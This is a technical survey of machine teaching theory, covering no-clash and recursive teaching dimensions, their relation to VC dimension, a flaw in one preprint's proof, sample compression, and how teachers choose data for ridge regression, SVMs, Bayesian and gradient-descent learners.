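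In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) asked how few examples a teacher can use while obeying the Goldman–Mathias criterion. In their model, each concept has a lesson, which is a set of examples labeled correctly for that concept. Two concepts *clash* if each one's lesson is also true of the other, and the only rule is that no two concepts may clash. The *no-clash teaching dimension* (NCTD) is the smallest possible size of the largest lesson under this rule.

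No model that obeys the criterion can do better, because its lessons can't clash either. If the lessons for A and B did clash, every example in the two lessons combined would be true of both A and B. A learner given the combined examples would have to answer A, because they include A's lesson and are all true of A. By the same reasoning it would also have to answer B, which is impossible.

Conversely, every scheme without clashes has a learner that obeys the criterion. This learner looks for a concept that agrees with all the examples and whose whole lesson is among them. There can't be two such concepts, because each would agree with the other's lesson and they would clash. Adding examples that are true of the target doesn't change the learner's answer, because the target still meets both conditions.

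The smallest interesting case has two instances, x₁ and x₂, with labels 0 and 1, and a class of all four combinations. A consistent learner needs both labels, so the teaching dimension is 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a no-clash scheme with one example per concept:

| Concept (x₁x₂) | Lesson | Other concept that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ = 0 | 01 |
| 01 | x₂ = 1 | 11 |
| 11 | x₁ = 1 | 10 |
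| 10 | x₂ = 0 | 00 |

There are six pairs to check:

| Pair | Why the two concepts don't clash |
|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | x₂ = 1 is false of 00 |
| 00 and 11 | x₁ = 0 is false of 11 |
| 00 and 10 | x₁ = 0 is false of 10 |
| 01 and 11 | x₁ = 1 is false of 01 |
| 01 and 10 | x₂ = 1 is false of 10 |
| 11 and 10 | x₂ = 0 is false of 11 |

A learner that sees only "x₁ = 0" answers 00, although 01 fits too. If it then sees "x₂ = 1", it answers 01, the only concept left. Changing its answer doesn't violate the criterion, because 00 doesn't fit "x₂ = 1". A single label conveys one bit, and the learner gets the other bit from the teacher's choice of instance.

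No order of preference could produce these answers, because the learner's preferences form a cycle. It prefers 00 to 01 when it sees "x₁ = 0", 01 to 11 when it sees "x₂ = 1", 11 to 10 when it sees "x₁ = 1", and 10 to 00 when it sees "x₂ = 0". Recursive teaching needs two examples, because whichever concept comes first in the plan, the teacher must distinguish it from all three others.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that no-clash teaching needs m/2 examples, rounded up, when the concepts are all 2^m ways of labelling m instances. The teacher can achieve this by splitting the instances into pairs and using the two-bit scheme for each pair. Fewer examples are not enough because two concepts that differ on just one instance will clash unless at least one of their lessons includes that instance. Each concept has m such neighbours, which makes m/2 neighbouring pairs per concept, since two concepts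 share each pair. An example in a concept's lesson can separate it from only one neighbour, so the lessons must contain at least m/2 examples on average.

For 20 instances, that means 10 examples, compared with 20 for recursive teaching. A private code could use just six, even if all labels had to be true. Each of the roughly one million concepts has 38,760 truthful lessons of six examples, and each such lesson is true of only 16,384 concepts, so every concept can have its own lesson. The Goldman–Mathias criterion therefore requires four more examples than a private code here.

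The two-bit scheme passes the Goldman–Mathias test for collusion, although it looks a lot like a code. It fails the test that Zilles and colleagues proposed, because swapping the names of x₁ and x₂ leaves the concept 00 unchanged but changes its lesson from "x₁ = 0" to "x₂ = 0", which the original scheme uses for 10.

### What teacher and learner have to share

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes several of these models by how the learner ranks the concepts that fit the examples. If the learner has no preference, the number of examples needed is the teaching dimension. If it ranks concepts in a fixed order, the number is the RTD, at least for finite classes. If the order can change with the set of concepts still possible, the number is the NCTD.

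The table compares the worst cases for the machine with 100 components, the bank's rules about ten facts, and the two bits:

| Learner | Choice among the concepts that fit | Machine | Bank | Two bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Keeps all of them | 100 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Balbach's | Rejects those with shorter lessons | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Recursive | Latest in the plan | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference-based | Most preferred | 1 | 2 | 2 |
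| No-clash | The one whose lesson is present | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No-clash teaching can't teach every one of the bank's rules with a single example, because each rule needs its own lesson and there are 59,050 rules but only 2,048 possible lessons with one labelled applicant.

A consistent learner only needs to share a class with its teacher. Balbach's learner also needs the teacher to keep lessons as short as possible and to carry the reasoning as far as the learner does. In recursive teaching, both sides can work out the layers from the class, so they don't need to agree on an order beforehand. In preference-based teaching they also need the same order, and in no-clash teaching they need the same list of lessons. Even sharing a class can be difficult, since Zilles and colleagues mention that a human teacher may not represent concepts in the same way as the machine.

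When the mechanic and the apprentice don't share these things, the result depends on which of them assumes too much. If the mechanic stops after "component 3 works" but the apprentice is a consistent learner, the apprentice learns almost nothing, but knows this and hasn't come to believe anything false.

It's worse if the apprentice reads a purpose into examples that had none. Suppose component 7 is faulty, and a mechanic who is just checking the parts in order says that component 1 works. A recursive learner concludes that nothing is faulty. It will correct itself if the mechanic reaches component 7, but if the mechanic stops earlier, it will be wrong and have no reason to doubt its answer.

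A teacher and learner who both reason, but follow different conventions, can do even worse. The two-bit scheme has a mirror image that teaches 00 by x₂ = 0, 10 by x₁ = 1, 11 by x₂ = 1 and 01 by x₁ = 0. Both schemes are valid, and nothing about the class favours either. If the teacher uses the original and the learner uses the mirror image, the learner infers 01 when taught 00, 11 when taught 01, 10 when taught 11 and 00 when taught 10. It gets every concept wrong, even though every label is true and fits the concept it infers. A consistent learner would have narrowed the four concepts down to two each time, including the right one.

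The teacher and learner also can't count on finding a no-clash scheme independently. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a program can decide in linear time whether a class has an RTD of 1, but they proved that the same question about the NCTD is NP-hard. Small classes are easy, since Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) proved in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* that any class of up to five concepts has a scheme with at most one example per concept. They also studied networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours. Two examples per concept are always enough there, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete. For networks in general, Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) showed in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* that the time needed to answer this question grows exponentially with the number of points, assuming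 a standard conjecture in complexity theory. For a large class, someone would probably have to find a scheme first and give it to both the teacher and the learner.

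## How teaching effort compares with the VC dimension

A class with a small VC dimension (VCD) takes few random examples to learn approximately, but it can still have a large teaching dimension, as in the example of the machine with at most one faulty component. Doliwa and colleagues found the first general connections between teaching and the VC dimension by using the recursive teaching dimension (RTD) instead.

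These connections only limit how far the RTD can rise above the VC dimension. The RTD can also be much lower. For the class of 1,024 concepts with identifying instances, the RTD is 1 and the VC dimension is 10.

### Why one easy concept is enough

Write TS_min(C) for the best-case teaching dimension of C, the number of examples needed to teach its easiest concept. Doliwa and colleagues showed that

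RTD(C) = max TS_min(C′), over all subclasses C′ of C.

The RTD can't be larger than this maximum, because a teacher can build a teaching plan by always taking the easiest remaining concept. At each step the remaining concepts form a subclass, and the number of examples in the lesson is exactly the TS_min of that subclass.

It can't be smaller either. In a best possible plan for the whole class, the lesson for the first member of any subclass C′ rules out every later concept, including the rest of C′. So the teacher can single out that member from the rest of C′ with at most RTD(C) examples.

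This makes the RTD much easier to bound than the teaching dimension. Removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so to show that every class of VC dimension at most d has an RTD of at most k, we only need to show that each such class contains one concept with a teaching set of at most k examples, however hard the other concepts are to teach.

### Classes that need no more than the VC dimension

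When the VC dimension is 1, one example is always enough. Among all examples that fit at least one concept, choose one that fits the fewest, say "x is +". Suppose two concepts fit it. They differ on some instance y, so the labels ++ and +− both occur on x and y. Since the VC dimension is 1, −+ or −− must be missing. If −+ is missing, every concept that labels y positive also labels x positive, but not the other way round. Then "y is +" fits fewer concepts than "x is +", which contradicts the choice. If −− is missing, the same argument works with "y is −".

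Doliwa and colleagues also proved that the RTD is at most the VC dimension for *intersection-closed* classes, in which the overlap of any two concepts is also a concept. Boxes are an example, as long as the class includes the empty box. Suppose the learner always picks the smallest concept that contains the positive examples. The teacher starts with enough positive examples to lead the learner to the target, then drops any that aren't needed. If m examples are left, the class can label those m instances in every possible way, because the smallest concept containing any subset of them leaves out the rest. If it contained another of the m instances, the teacher would have dropped that example as unnecessary. So m is at most the VC dimension.

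In *maximum* classes the two numbers are equal. A class of VC dimension d on n instances can have at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

concepts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i instances out of n, and a maximum class has exactly that many. The four cut-offs on three instances form a maximum class with d = 1, and so do the n + 1 possible states of the machine with n components.

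### Bounds for every class

The simplest general bound comes from halving the class repeatedly. The teacher picks any instance on which the remaining concepts disagree and shows it with the label that the minority of them give it. At most half the concepts survive each time, so TS_min is at most log₂|C|. That is no more than 20 examples for a class of a million concepts, but the bound grows with the size of the class even if the VC dimension stays the same.

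Moran and colleagues (2015) reduced the dependence on class size with a bound on the order of d · 2^d · log log|C|. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016) removed that dependence in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, proving that the RTD is at most d · 2^(d+1).

A short argument gives a bound of this kind by lowering the VC dimension d one step at a time. Let k = 2^d(d − 1) + 1. Among all sets of k examples that at least one concept fits, choose the set S that the fewest concepts fit. The concepts that fit S have a VC dimension of at most d − 1.

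Suppose instead that the concepts that fit S could still label some set Z of d instances in all 2^d ways. Take one of these labellings, p, and call an example in S *redundant for p* if every concept in the whole class that labels Z as in p agrees with that example. At most d − 1 examples can be redundant for p. If there were d of them, we could replace them with the d examples that give Z the labels in p. The new set would also have k examples, but the only concepts that fit it would be those that fit S and label Z as in p. There are fewer of these than there are concepts that fit S, which contradicts the choice of S.

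Across all 2^d labellings, then, at most 2^d(d − 1) examples in S are redundant for some labelling. S has one more example than that, so at least one isn't redundant for any labelling. The class can therefore combine each labelling of Z with either label on this example's instance. This means it can label d + 1 instances in every possible way, which is impossible for a class of VC dimension d.

Repeating the step until the VC dimension reaches zero leaves a single concept. The examples add up to 2^(d+1)(d − 2) + d + 4, which is less than d · 2^(d+1). For d = 2, the total is six.

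Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) replaced the exponential bound with a quadratic one of about 39.4d² in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*. For d = 10, this lowers the limit from 20,480 examples to about 3,940, though the exponential bound is still smaller up to d = 7. Both limits are far above the 20 examples that halving gives for a million concepts, so these bounds are little help in estimating the teaching effort for a class of ordinary size. They matter because they hold for any finite class, however large.

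### Warmuth's class

The RTD can exceed the VC dimension, though Doliwa and colleagues describe such classes as rare. The standard example, which Manfred Warmuth found, is a class of ten concepts on five instances. The last two columns of the table are for no-clash teaching.

| Concept | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | No-clash lesson | Other concept that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | + | + | − | − | − | x₄ is −, x₅ is − | a₂ |
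| a₂ | − | + | + | − | − | x₅ is −, x₁ is − | a₃ |
| a₃ | − | − | + | + | − | x₁ is −, x₂ is − | a₄ |
| a₄ | − | − | − | + | + | x₂ is −, x₃ is − | a₅ |
| a₅ | + | − | − | − | + | x₃ is −, x₄ is − | a₁ |
| b₁ | + | + | − | + | − | x₁ is +, x₂ is + | a₁ |
| b₂ | − | + | + | − | + | x₂ is +, x₃ is + | a₂ |
| b₃ | + | − | + | + | − | x₃ is +, x₄ is + | a₃ |
| b₄ | − | + | − | + | + | x₄ is +, x₅ is + | a₄ |
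| b₅ | + | − | + | − | + | x₅ is +, x₁ is + | a₅ |

The VC dimension is 2 because any two instances show all four combinations of labels, but no three show all eight. If we treat x₅ and x₁ as neighbours, three instances in a row are never labelled +++, and any other three are never labelled −−−.

Two examples never identify a concept, because every way of labeling two instances fits two or three concepts. Every concept, including the easiest, therefore needs three examples, so both the teaching dimension and the RTD are 3.

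The gap also exists in larger classes. If we put k copies of the table side by side and let each concept combine one row from every copy, the VC dimension is 2k and the RTD is 3k. *Open Problem* (Simon and Zilles, 2015) gives this ratio of 3/2 as the largest known. Chen, Cheng and Tang then found classes with a VC dimension of 3k and an RTD of 5k, which raised the largest known ratio to 5/3.

### Is the bound linear?

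Simon and Zilles asked whether the RTD grows at most linearly with the VC dimension. The known examples are consistent with a linear bound, as are results for particular kinds of concepts. For instance, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) adds evidence for a linear bound from a family of concepts defined on networks. For arbitrary classes, though, the best known upper bound is still quadratic.

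In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) explain why the usual proof method has trouble producing better bounds. All the general bounds above rely on a greedy strategy that repeatedly adds the k examples that leave the fewest concepts, until only one concept is left. Unlike the greedy algorithm for a fixed target, this strategy can end at any concept.

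With k = 1, the strategy may do no better than halving. Compton and colleagues show this with a class of rectangles whose VC dimension is at most 4. The rectangles come in N levels, and each level has more than twice as many as all the lower levels combined. Every rectangle in a level contains that level's centre point, and no rectangle in a lower level does. The greedy strategy always labels the centre point of the highest remaining level as outside, because this removes the whole level. It removes nothing from the lower levels, so the strategy needs at least N examples. The number of rectangles is exponential in N, so N is proportional to log|C|. The class does contain a concept with a small teaching set, but the strategy eliminates it by always choosing the example that rules out the most concepts at that step.

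If the greedy method chooses two examples at a time, the teaching set for a fixed VC dimension d grows at most like log log|C| instead of log|C|. But for every number of examples k from 2 up to a small constant times d, there are classes for which choosing k at a time still gives a teaching set that grows like log log|C|, so a sharper analysis of small batches can't prove the linear bound.

None of this is evidence against the bound. If every class has a concept with a teaching set of at most k examples, the greedy strategy with batches of size k finds such a set in its first round, because no batch can leave fewer than one concept. So if a linear bound holds, the strategy must go from failing to finishing immediately as k grows from a small multiple of d to a larger one. A proof would have to show how roughly d examples can together identify a concept when smaller groups of them aren't enough.

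### Teaching in sequence

Mansouri and colleagues did obtain a bound linear in the VC dimension, d, but for a different kind of learner, whose preferences depend on its current guess and its version space. The teacher gives the examples one at a time, and with suitably constructed preferences, the learner needs at most d examples.

Put the instances in a fixed order, and let the learner start with a guess h. At each instance x in turn, set aside a group containing every remaining concept that disagrees with h on x and has a *twin*. A concept's twin is another remaining concept that differs from it on x but agrees with it on every later instance. After the last instance, every concept except h is in some group.

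Each group has a VC dimension of at most d − 1. If a group can label some later instances in every possible way, its twins can do the same with the opposite label on x. The whole class can then label those instances and x together in every possible way.

To teach a concept in the group for x, the teacher first shows x. This contradicts the learner's guess, so the learner concludes that the target is in that group. It then picks a new guess from the group, and the procedure repeats on the later instances, where the VC dimension is at least one lower. For Warmuth's class, two examples are enough instead of three.

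The saving comes from the order of the examples. For the four concepts on two instances, with −− as the first guess, the group for x₁ contains +− and ++, and the group for x₂ contains only −+. To teach ++, the teacher shows "x₁ is +", then "x₂ is +" if the learner's new guess is +−. If the teacher starts with x₂ instead, the learner concludes that the target is −+. When it then sees "x₁ is +", no concept in the group for x₂ fits.

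This learner keeps its guess as long as the examples agree with it, so once it reaches the right answer, further true examples can't change it. Before that, though, a true example at the wrong moment can send it to the wrong group. The learner and teacher also have to share the order of instances, the groups and the successive guesses. The linear bound therefore doesn't answer Simon and Zilles's question, which is about unordered sets of examples.

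### No-clash teaching and a proof that fails

No-clash teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching, so the quadratic bound also applies to the no-clash teaching dimension (NCTD). A much stronger bound could also hold, with the NCTD never exceeding the VC dimension. Warmuth's class is not a counterexample. In the table, besides its own concept, each lesson for an a-concept fits only the next a-concept in the cycle, and each lesson for a b-concept fits only one a-concept. No two concepts fit each other's lessons, so two examples are enough.

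*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint by Jiahua Liu and Benchong Li, presents a proof for all finite classes. For a class of VC dimension d, the proof looks for sets of d examples that fit exactly one remaining concept and uses each set as the lesson for that concept. It then removes those concepts and repeats the search. If every search finds such a set until no concepts remain, the lessons can't clash, because the lesson for a concept removed earlier never fits one removed later.

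The proof in the version of April 2, 2026 breaks down at its second lemma, which asserts that the search always finds such a set:

1. The lemma would give every finite class of VC dimension d a concept with a teaching set of d examples.
2. The same would hold for every subclass, since its VC dimension is no higher. By the formula at the start of this section, the RTD would never exceed the VC dimension.
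3. Warmuth's class has a VC dimension of 2 and an RTD of 3, so the lemma is false.

On Warmuth's class, the search stops in its first round without removing anything. The preprint argues that if every set of d examples fitted at least two concepts or none, the VC dimension would have to be at least d + 1. That doesn't follow, because the pairs of concepts may differ on different instances. In the table, a₁ and b₁ both have ++ on x₁ and x₂, and differ only on x₄. The concepts a₃ and a₄ both have −− on these instances, and differ only on x₃ and x₅, so no third instance separates both pairs.

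The error does not settle whether the inequality holds. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still called it an open question, but they proved it for the networks without crossing lines described earlier, where each concept is a point and its direct neighbours. Their bound of two examples satisfies the inequality when the VC dimension is 2 or more, and the argument for classes with VC dimension 1 already gives lessons of one example.

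Their proof uses the fact that such a network always has a point with at most five neighbours. If it has four or fewer, the point and its neighbours are the centres of at most five concepts, and one example for each is enough to keep them from clashing. Adding the point itself to each of these lessons separates these concepts from all the others, because no concept centred further away contains it. The teacher can then remove these concepts and repeat the process on the rest. When every point has at least five neighbours, Khazaliya and Kuske find one with exactly five for which the same method works. The previous bound for these networks, from Bhore and colleagues, was five examples.

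### Compressing a sample

A related problem is to compress a labelled sample instead of teaching a target concept. A *sample compression scheme* keeps a few of the sample's examples, sometimes with a few extra bits, and must recover the labels of the whole sample from them. For rectangles, it can keep one positive example for each side and reconstruct the smallest rectangle that contains them. Unlike a teacher, the scheme can use only examples that are already in the sample, but it doesn't have to identify the concept. For maximum classes, Doliwa and colleagues showed how to turn teaching plans in which no two lessons use the same set of instances into compression schemes, and vice versa. They also pointed out that if the RTD isn't linear in the VC dimension, then not every class can be fitted into a maximum class whose VC dimension is larger by only a fixed constant factor. Fitting classes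 into maximum classes in this way had seemed a promising method for getting compression schemes of linear size. Later work proved that it can't always be done, but didn't settle whether the RTD is linear in the VC dimension.

In November, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits are enough to compress any class. Until then, the best schemes for arbitrary classes had size exponential in d. Cogentic, a multi-agent system at Google running on Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof autonomously for about $344, starting with a bound of roughly d¹⁶ and improving it in several stages. The scheme uses most of the examples, without their labels, to pick out a pool of concepts, and uses the labelled ones to set each concept's weight in a vote. Like a recursive learner, it uses a fixed order of concepts,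 but Cai and colleagues note that any order will do, whereas recursive teaching needs one tailored to the class. Their result doesn't improve the quadratic bound on the RTD. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, still lists linear-size compression as open. Chernikov's own schemes always return a concept from the original class, which a vote need not do, but their size is exponential in d.

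## Teaching learners that fit a model by optimisation

A consistent learner keeps every concept that fits the examples, but most machine-learning programs return a single model. They use a *loss function* to measure how badly a model does on the training data, often add a penalty for large weights, and choose the model with the lowest total. They settle on one model even when infinitely many fit the data, and a teacher who knows how the learner chooses can exploit this.

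If the cut-off is again 0.3 and the nearest examples in the teacher's pool are at 0.25 and 0.35, a consistent learner could be off by 0.05. A *support vector machine* (SVM) in its strictest form puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, so its cut-off is exactly 0.3. Liu and Zhu (2015) use a similar case in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* to show that two examples can teach an SVM a cut-off that no finite number of examples could teach a consistent learner.

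### A problem inside a problem

Zhu and colleagues write teaching as one optimisation problem with another inside it. The teacher looks for the training set D that minimises

TeachingRisk(ŵ) + c · TeachingCost(D),

where ŵ is the model that the learner fits to D. The teaching risk measures how far ŵ is from what the teacher wants, for example by its squared distance from the target. It can also be the error on a set of test cases, in which case the teacher doesn't need to know the target's weights. The number c sets how much the cost of the data matters. To judge a single candidate D, the teacher has to work out what the learner would learn from it.

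The teaching dimension is a special case. Let the cost be the number of examples, let the learner return its version space, and let the risk be zero if the version space contains only the target and infinite otherwise. The lowest-cost D with a finite risk is then a smallest teaching set.

With a finite penalty for failure, the best lesson can be very different. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, measures the risk as −ln p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the target after the lesson. Suppose the target is "nothing is faulty" in the machine with 100 components, and all 101 answers start out equally likely. After the teacher has shown j working components, 101 − j answers remain, so the total is

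ln(101 − j) + cj.

The first example lowers the risk by only 0.01, but the last one lowers it by 0.69, so stopping partway is never best. The teacher should show all 100 components if the penalty per example is below about 0.046, and none if it is higher.

Teaching effort can depend on more than the number of examples. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has trouble telling similar items apart, so the effort is a constant c divided by the gap between the two examples on either side of a cut-off. The best gap is exactly c. For c = 0.01 and a cut-off of 0.3, the teacher should show 0.295 and 0.305, although a smaller gap would pin down the cut-off more precisely.

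Finding the best D is NP-hard in general, since the problem includes set cover. For some learners, though, there is a simple formula.

### A false label for a true model

A linear model predicts a number x·w from the features x and the weights w, just as a linear reward does. *Ridge regression* fits such a model with a penalty on large weights. Given one example x with label y, it minimises

½(x·w − y)² + ½λ|w|²,

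where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps noisy data from producing extreme weights, but it also pulls every answer towards zero.

Liu and Zhu showed that one example is enough to teach any target w* other than zero. At the lowest point of the formula above, its gradient is zero:

(x·w − y)x + λw = 0, or λw = (y − x·w)x.

The learned weights are therefore always a multiple of x, so the teacher has to choose x = a·w* for some non-zero number a. Substituting this and w = w* gives

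λw* = (y − a|w*|²) · a·w*, and so y = a|w*|² + λ/a.

The penalty makes the function bowl-shaped, with only one lowest point, so the learner can't end up anywhere else.

The correct label for x is x·w* = a|w*|². The label needed to teach the target differs from it by λ/a, which is never zero.

In one dimension, let x = 1, λ = 1 and w* = 4. With the true label 4, the learner minimises ½(w − 4)² + ½w². The derivative is 2w − 4, so it learns w = 2. With the label 8, the derivative is 2w − 8, so it learns w = 4. A teacher may therefore have to give a false label to teach the true model, because the error in the label cancels the learner's bias towards zero. A person might exaggerate a preference to an AI for the same reason.

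Adding more honest examples can bring the learner close to a non-zero target, but no finite set of them can teach it exactly. When every label is correct, the examples contribute nothing to the gradient at w*. The penalty's gradient, λw*, remains, so w* is not the minimum. After n copies of x = 1 with the label 4, the learner's weight is 4n/(n + 1), which is 3.6 for nine copies and 3.96 for 99. A single honest example at x = 10 also gives 3.96.

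A teacher who wants exactly 4 can use n copies of the example, each with the label 4(1 + 1/n). The label is 8 for one copy, 5 for four copies and 4.04 for 100, so with plenty of data the labels need to be only slightly false.

The teacher also needs to know λ to correct the label. If the learner had no penalty, the uncorrected label would teach the target weight, and the label 8 would teach a weight of 8. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a target of 1, in which the teacher assumes λ = 1 and labels x = 1 with a 2, but the learner has λ = 2 and learns 2/3. A learner given the teacher's assumed λ could work out the intended target and replace the label with 3, the correct label for its own penalty.

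Alternatively, the teacher can test the learner. In the example with a target of 4, suppose the teacher first gives the correct label 4 at x = 1 and then asks for a prediction at the same point. The learner should answer 4/(1 + λ), so if it answers 2, the teacher can infer that λ = 1. A second example at x = 1 with the label 8 then brings the weight to (4 + 8)/(1 + 2) = 4. If the learner's answers are noisy, the teacher needs more than one test.

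### Learners with prior beliefs

The penalty in ridge regression acts like a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. A *Bayesian learner* represents such beliefs explicitly as probabilities and updates them with each example. Zhu showed that the teacher should overshoot for this learner too.

Suppose a learner believes that parcels weigh 10 kg on average, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from k parcels it had already weighed. The true average is 12 kg. If the teacher shows n parcels, their average weight should be

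12 + (k/n)(12 − 10).

With k = 1, a single parcel should weigh 14 kg, and four parcels should average 12.5 kg. In both cases the learner estimates 12 kg.

How many parcels to show depends on the effort each one takes. More parcels make the learner surer of the right answer, but each one adds less. With Zhu's measure of risk, the best number is 1/(2c) − k, where c is the effort per parcel and k is how firm the learner's initial beliefs are. For c = 0.1, this is four parcels when k = 1 and none when k is 5 or more, because a learner with beliefs that firm would change its mind too little to justify the effort.

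In another of Zhu's examples, three kinds of item make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the total. The learner starts with these proportions in reverse, as if it had already seen six items of the first kind, three of the second and one of the third. Each item the teacher shows has a cost of 0.3. The table shows the learner's average estimate after each of three lessons, and the total of risk and cost that Zhu reports.

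| Items shown of each kind | Learner's estimate afterwards | Risk plus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 8 | 30%, 25%, 45% | 2.65 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 35%, 30%, 35% | 4.51 |
| 317, 965, 1,933 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 956.25 |

The first lesson leaves out the first kind because the learner already overestimates it. The second matches the true proportions exactly, yet it does only slightly better than ten items drawn at random, which average 4.97. The third, which Zhu's algorithm finds when there is no penalty for using more examples, contains enough data to outweigh the learner's prior belief.

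### Exact weights or the right boundary

SVMs and *logistic regression* classify x as positive if x·w is above zero. If y is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, the SVM's loss on an example is max(1 − y(x·w), 0), and logistic regression's is ln(1 + exp(−y(x·w))). Using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a linear reward to comparisons between two trajectories is also logistic regression, where x is the difference between the trajectories' features.

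Liu and Zhu worked out how many examples each learner needs. The last column shows the results of their formulas for λ = 1 and weights of length 4.

| Learner | Examples for the right boundary | Examples for the exact weights | With λ = 1 and length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | – | 1 | 1 |
| SVM | 1 | λ\|w*\|², rounded up | 16 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | λ\|w*\|²/0.2785, rounded up | 58 |

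The differences come from how strongly one example can counteract the penalty. Where the learner's objective is lowest, the examples' effects must balance the penalty's. Multiplying both sides of that balance by w* shows that the examples' contributions must add up to λ|w*|². If m = y(x·w*), a logistic example contributes m/(1 + e^m), which is at most 0.2785. An SVM example contributes at most 1, because its loss stops falling once m exceeds 1. A ridge regression example has no such limit, because the teacher can make its label as large as necessary.

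A classifier's labels can only be positive or negative, so the teacher can't exaggerate them and has to repeat examples instead. For the SVM with a target weight of 4, the teacher shows x = 0.25, correctly labelled positive, 16 times. Each copy adds 0.25 to the weight.

If only the boundary matters, the first copy is enough, because weights of 0.25 and 4 label every x the same way. The larger weight does make predictions more confident. In logistic regression, it gives an item at x = 1 a 98 per cent chance of being positive, compared with 56 per cent for the smaller weight. For a reward function, the length of the weights often doesn't matter, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

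These figures are for boundaries that pass through the origin. If the learner can also shift the boundary, teaching the boundary takes two examples, one on each side, and teaching ridge regression its exact weights also takes two, however many features there are. With 1,000 features, the VC dimension of such boundaries is 1,001, so a learner given random examples would need far more than two.

### Teaching one step at a time

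So far the learner has gone straight to the lowest point of its loss. Neural networks and many other models get there gradually, by *gradient descent*. At each step, the learner computes the gradient g of its loss on an example and changes its weights from w to w − ηg, where η is the *learning rate*. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, let the teacher choose each example after seeing the current weights. The squared distance to the target after one step is

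|w − w*|² + η²|g|² − 2η(w − w*)·g.

Liu and colleagues call |g|² the *difficulty* of the example and (w − w*)·g its *usefulness*. The teacher picks the example that makes this distance smallest, so the example should be useful without being too difficult for the current learning rate.

A difficult example can move a learner away from its target. Suppose a learner without a penalty starts at w = 0, with a target of 4, a squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. A correctly labelled example at x = 1 removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 57 such steps the learner is within 0.01 of the target, and each further decimal place takes about 22 more. An example at x = 3.16 removes almost the entire error in one step. At x = 5, however, the step is so large that it takes the weight from 0 to 10, which is further from the target than where it started.

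With several features, the direction of an example's feature vector also matters. Suppose the learner's weights are (4, 1) and the target is (4, 4). An example with features (1, 0) changes nothing, because the learner already predicts its label correctly. A teacher who can see the weights would choose (0, 1), because only the second weight is wrong. A teacher who chooses at random can't avoid examples the learner already predicts correctly.

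Liu and colleagues proved that such a teacher can bring the learner within ε of the target in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The result requires a suitable loss function and a teacher who knows the learner's weights, loss and learning rate and can create any example up to a certain size. A teacher who can only rescale examples from a pool may need more steps, but the number is still proportional to log(1/ε) if the pool covers enough directions.

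A teacher that always picks the best example for the next step isn't always best in the long run. Liu and colleagues show that it is never slower than a teacher that picks at random if, of any two learners, the one closer to the target is still at least as close as the other after each sees its best next example. The squared loss meets this condition when the teacher can use any feature vector up to a given length.

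A teacher may not be able to read the learner's weights, so Liu and colleagues also tested two teachers that see only the learner's predictions. The "surrogate" teacher estimates an example's usefulness by how much worse the learner does on it than the target would. The "imitation" teacher uses the predictions to train its own copy of the learner, then chooses examples for the copy. When the learner had to tell handwritten digits apart, the imitation teacher sped up learning almost as much as the teacher with full access. The surrogate did poorly with an SVM, probably because its estimate of usefulness was too rough. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) continues this work on teachers that can't see inside the learner.

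On artificial data, learners also improved more slowly when they received the teacher's chosen examples in a random order instead of the teacher's order. With digits, the teacher tended to start with easy ones and move on to harder ones. If a learner has time to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss over the whole data set, the order no longer affects the result. Adapting to the learner therefore helps most when the learner has few training steps, or when the teacher has to find out what kind of learner it is teaching.

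### One data set for a mixed class

A teacher often has to use the same data for several learners. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, studied this for ridge regression with different penalties. With one feature, a learner's weight is

p/(λ + s),

where p is the sum of x·y over all examples and s is the sum of x². Two learners with different values of λ always get different weights from the same data, unless both get zero. No finite data set can therefore teach both of them a non-zero target exactly. More data does bring them closer together, because λ matters less as s grows.

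In a simulation, Zhu, Liu and Lopes taught 1,000 learners with penalties from 0.1 to 10. Each learner's weight had to be within 0.1 of the target, which was 1, and x could be at most 1. The whole class needed 45 examples, all with x = 1 and the label 1.101. These gave the learner with the weakest penalty a weight of about 1.099 and the one with the strongest about 0.901, both just within the allowed range. The number of examples depends on the range of penalties, not on the number of learners.

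The teacher can use fewer examples by splitting the class into 12 groups of learners with similar penalties. Each group needs only one example, whereas teaching each learner separately would take 1,000 examples in total. The example's label rises with the group's penalties, up to 10.496 for the last group. Splitting the class at random doesn't help, because each group contains nearly the full range of penalties and needs about as many examples as the whole class.

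Zhu, Liu and Lopes require success for the worst learner. A teacher could instead aim for the best average result, which would give less weight to the extremes.

### Choosing data for neural networks

There is no formula for what a large neural network will learn from a given data set. To find out, the teacher would have to train the network separately on each data set under consideration.

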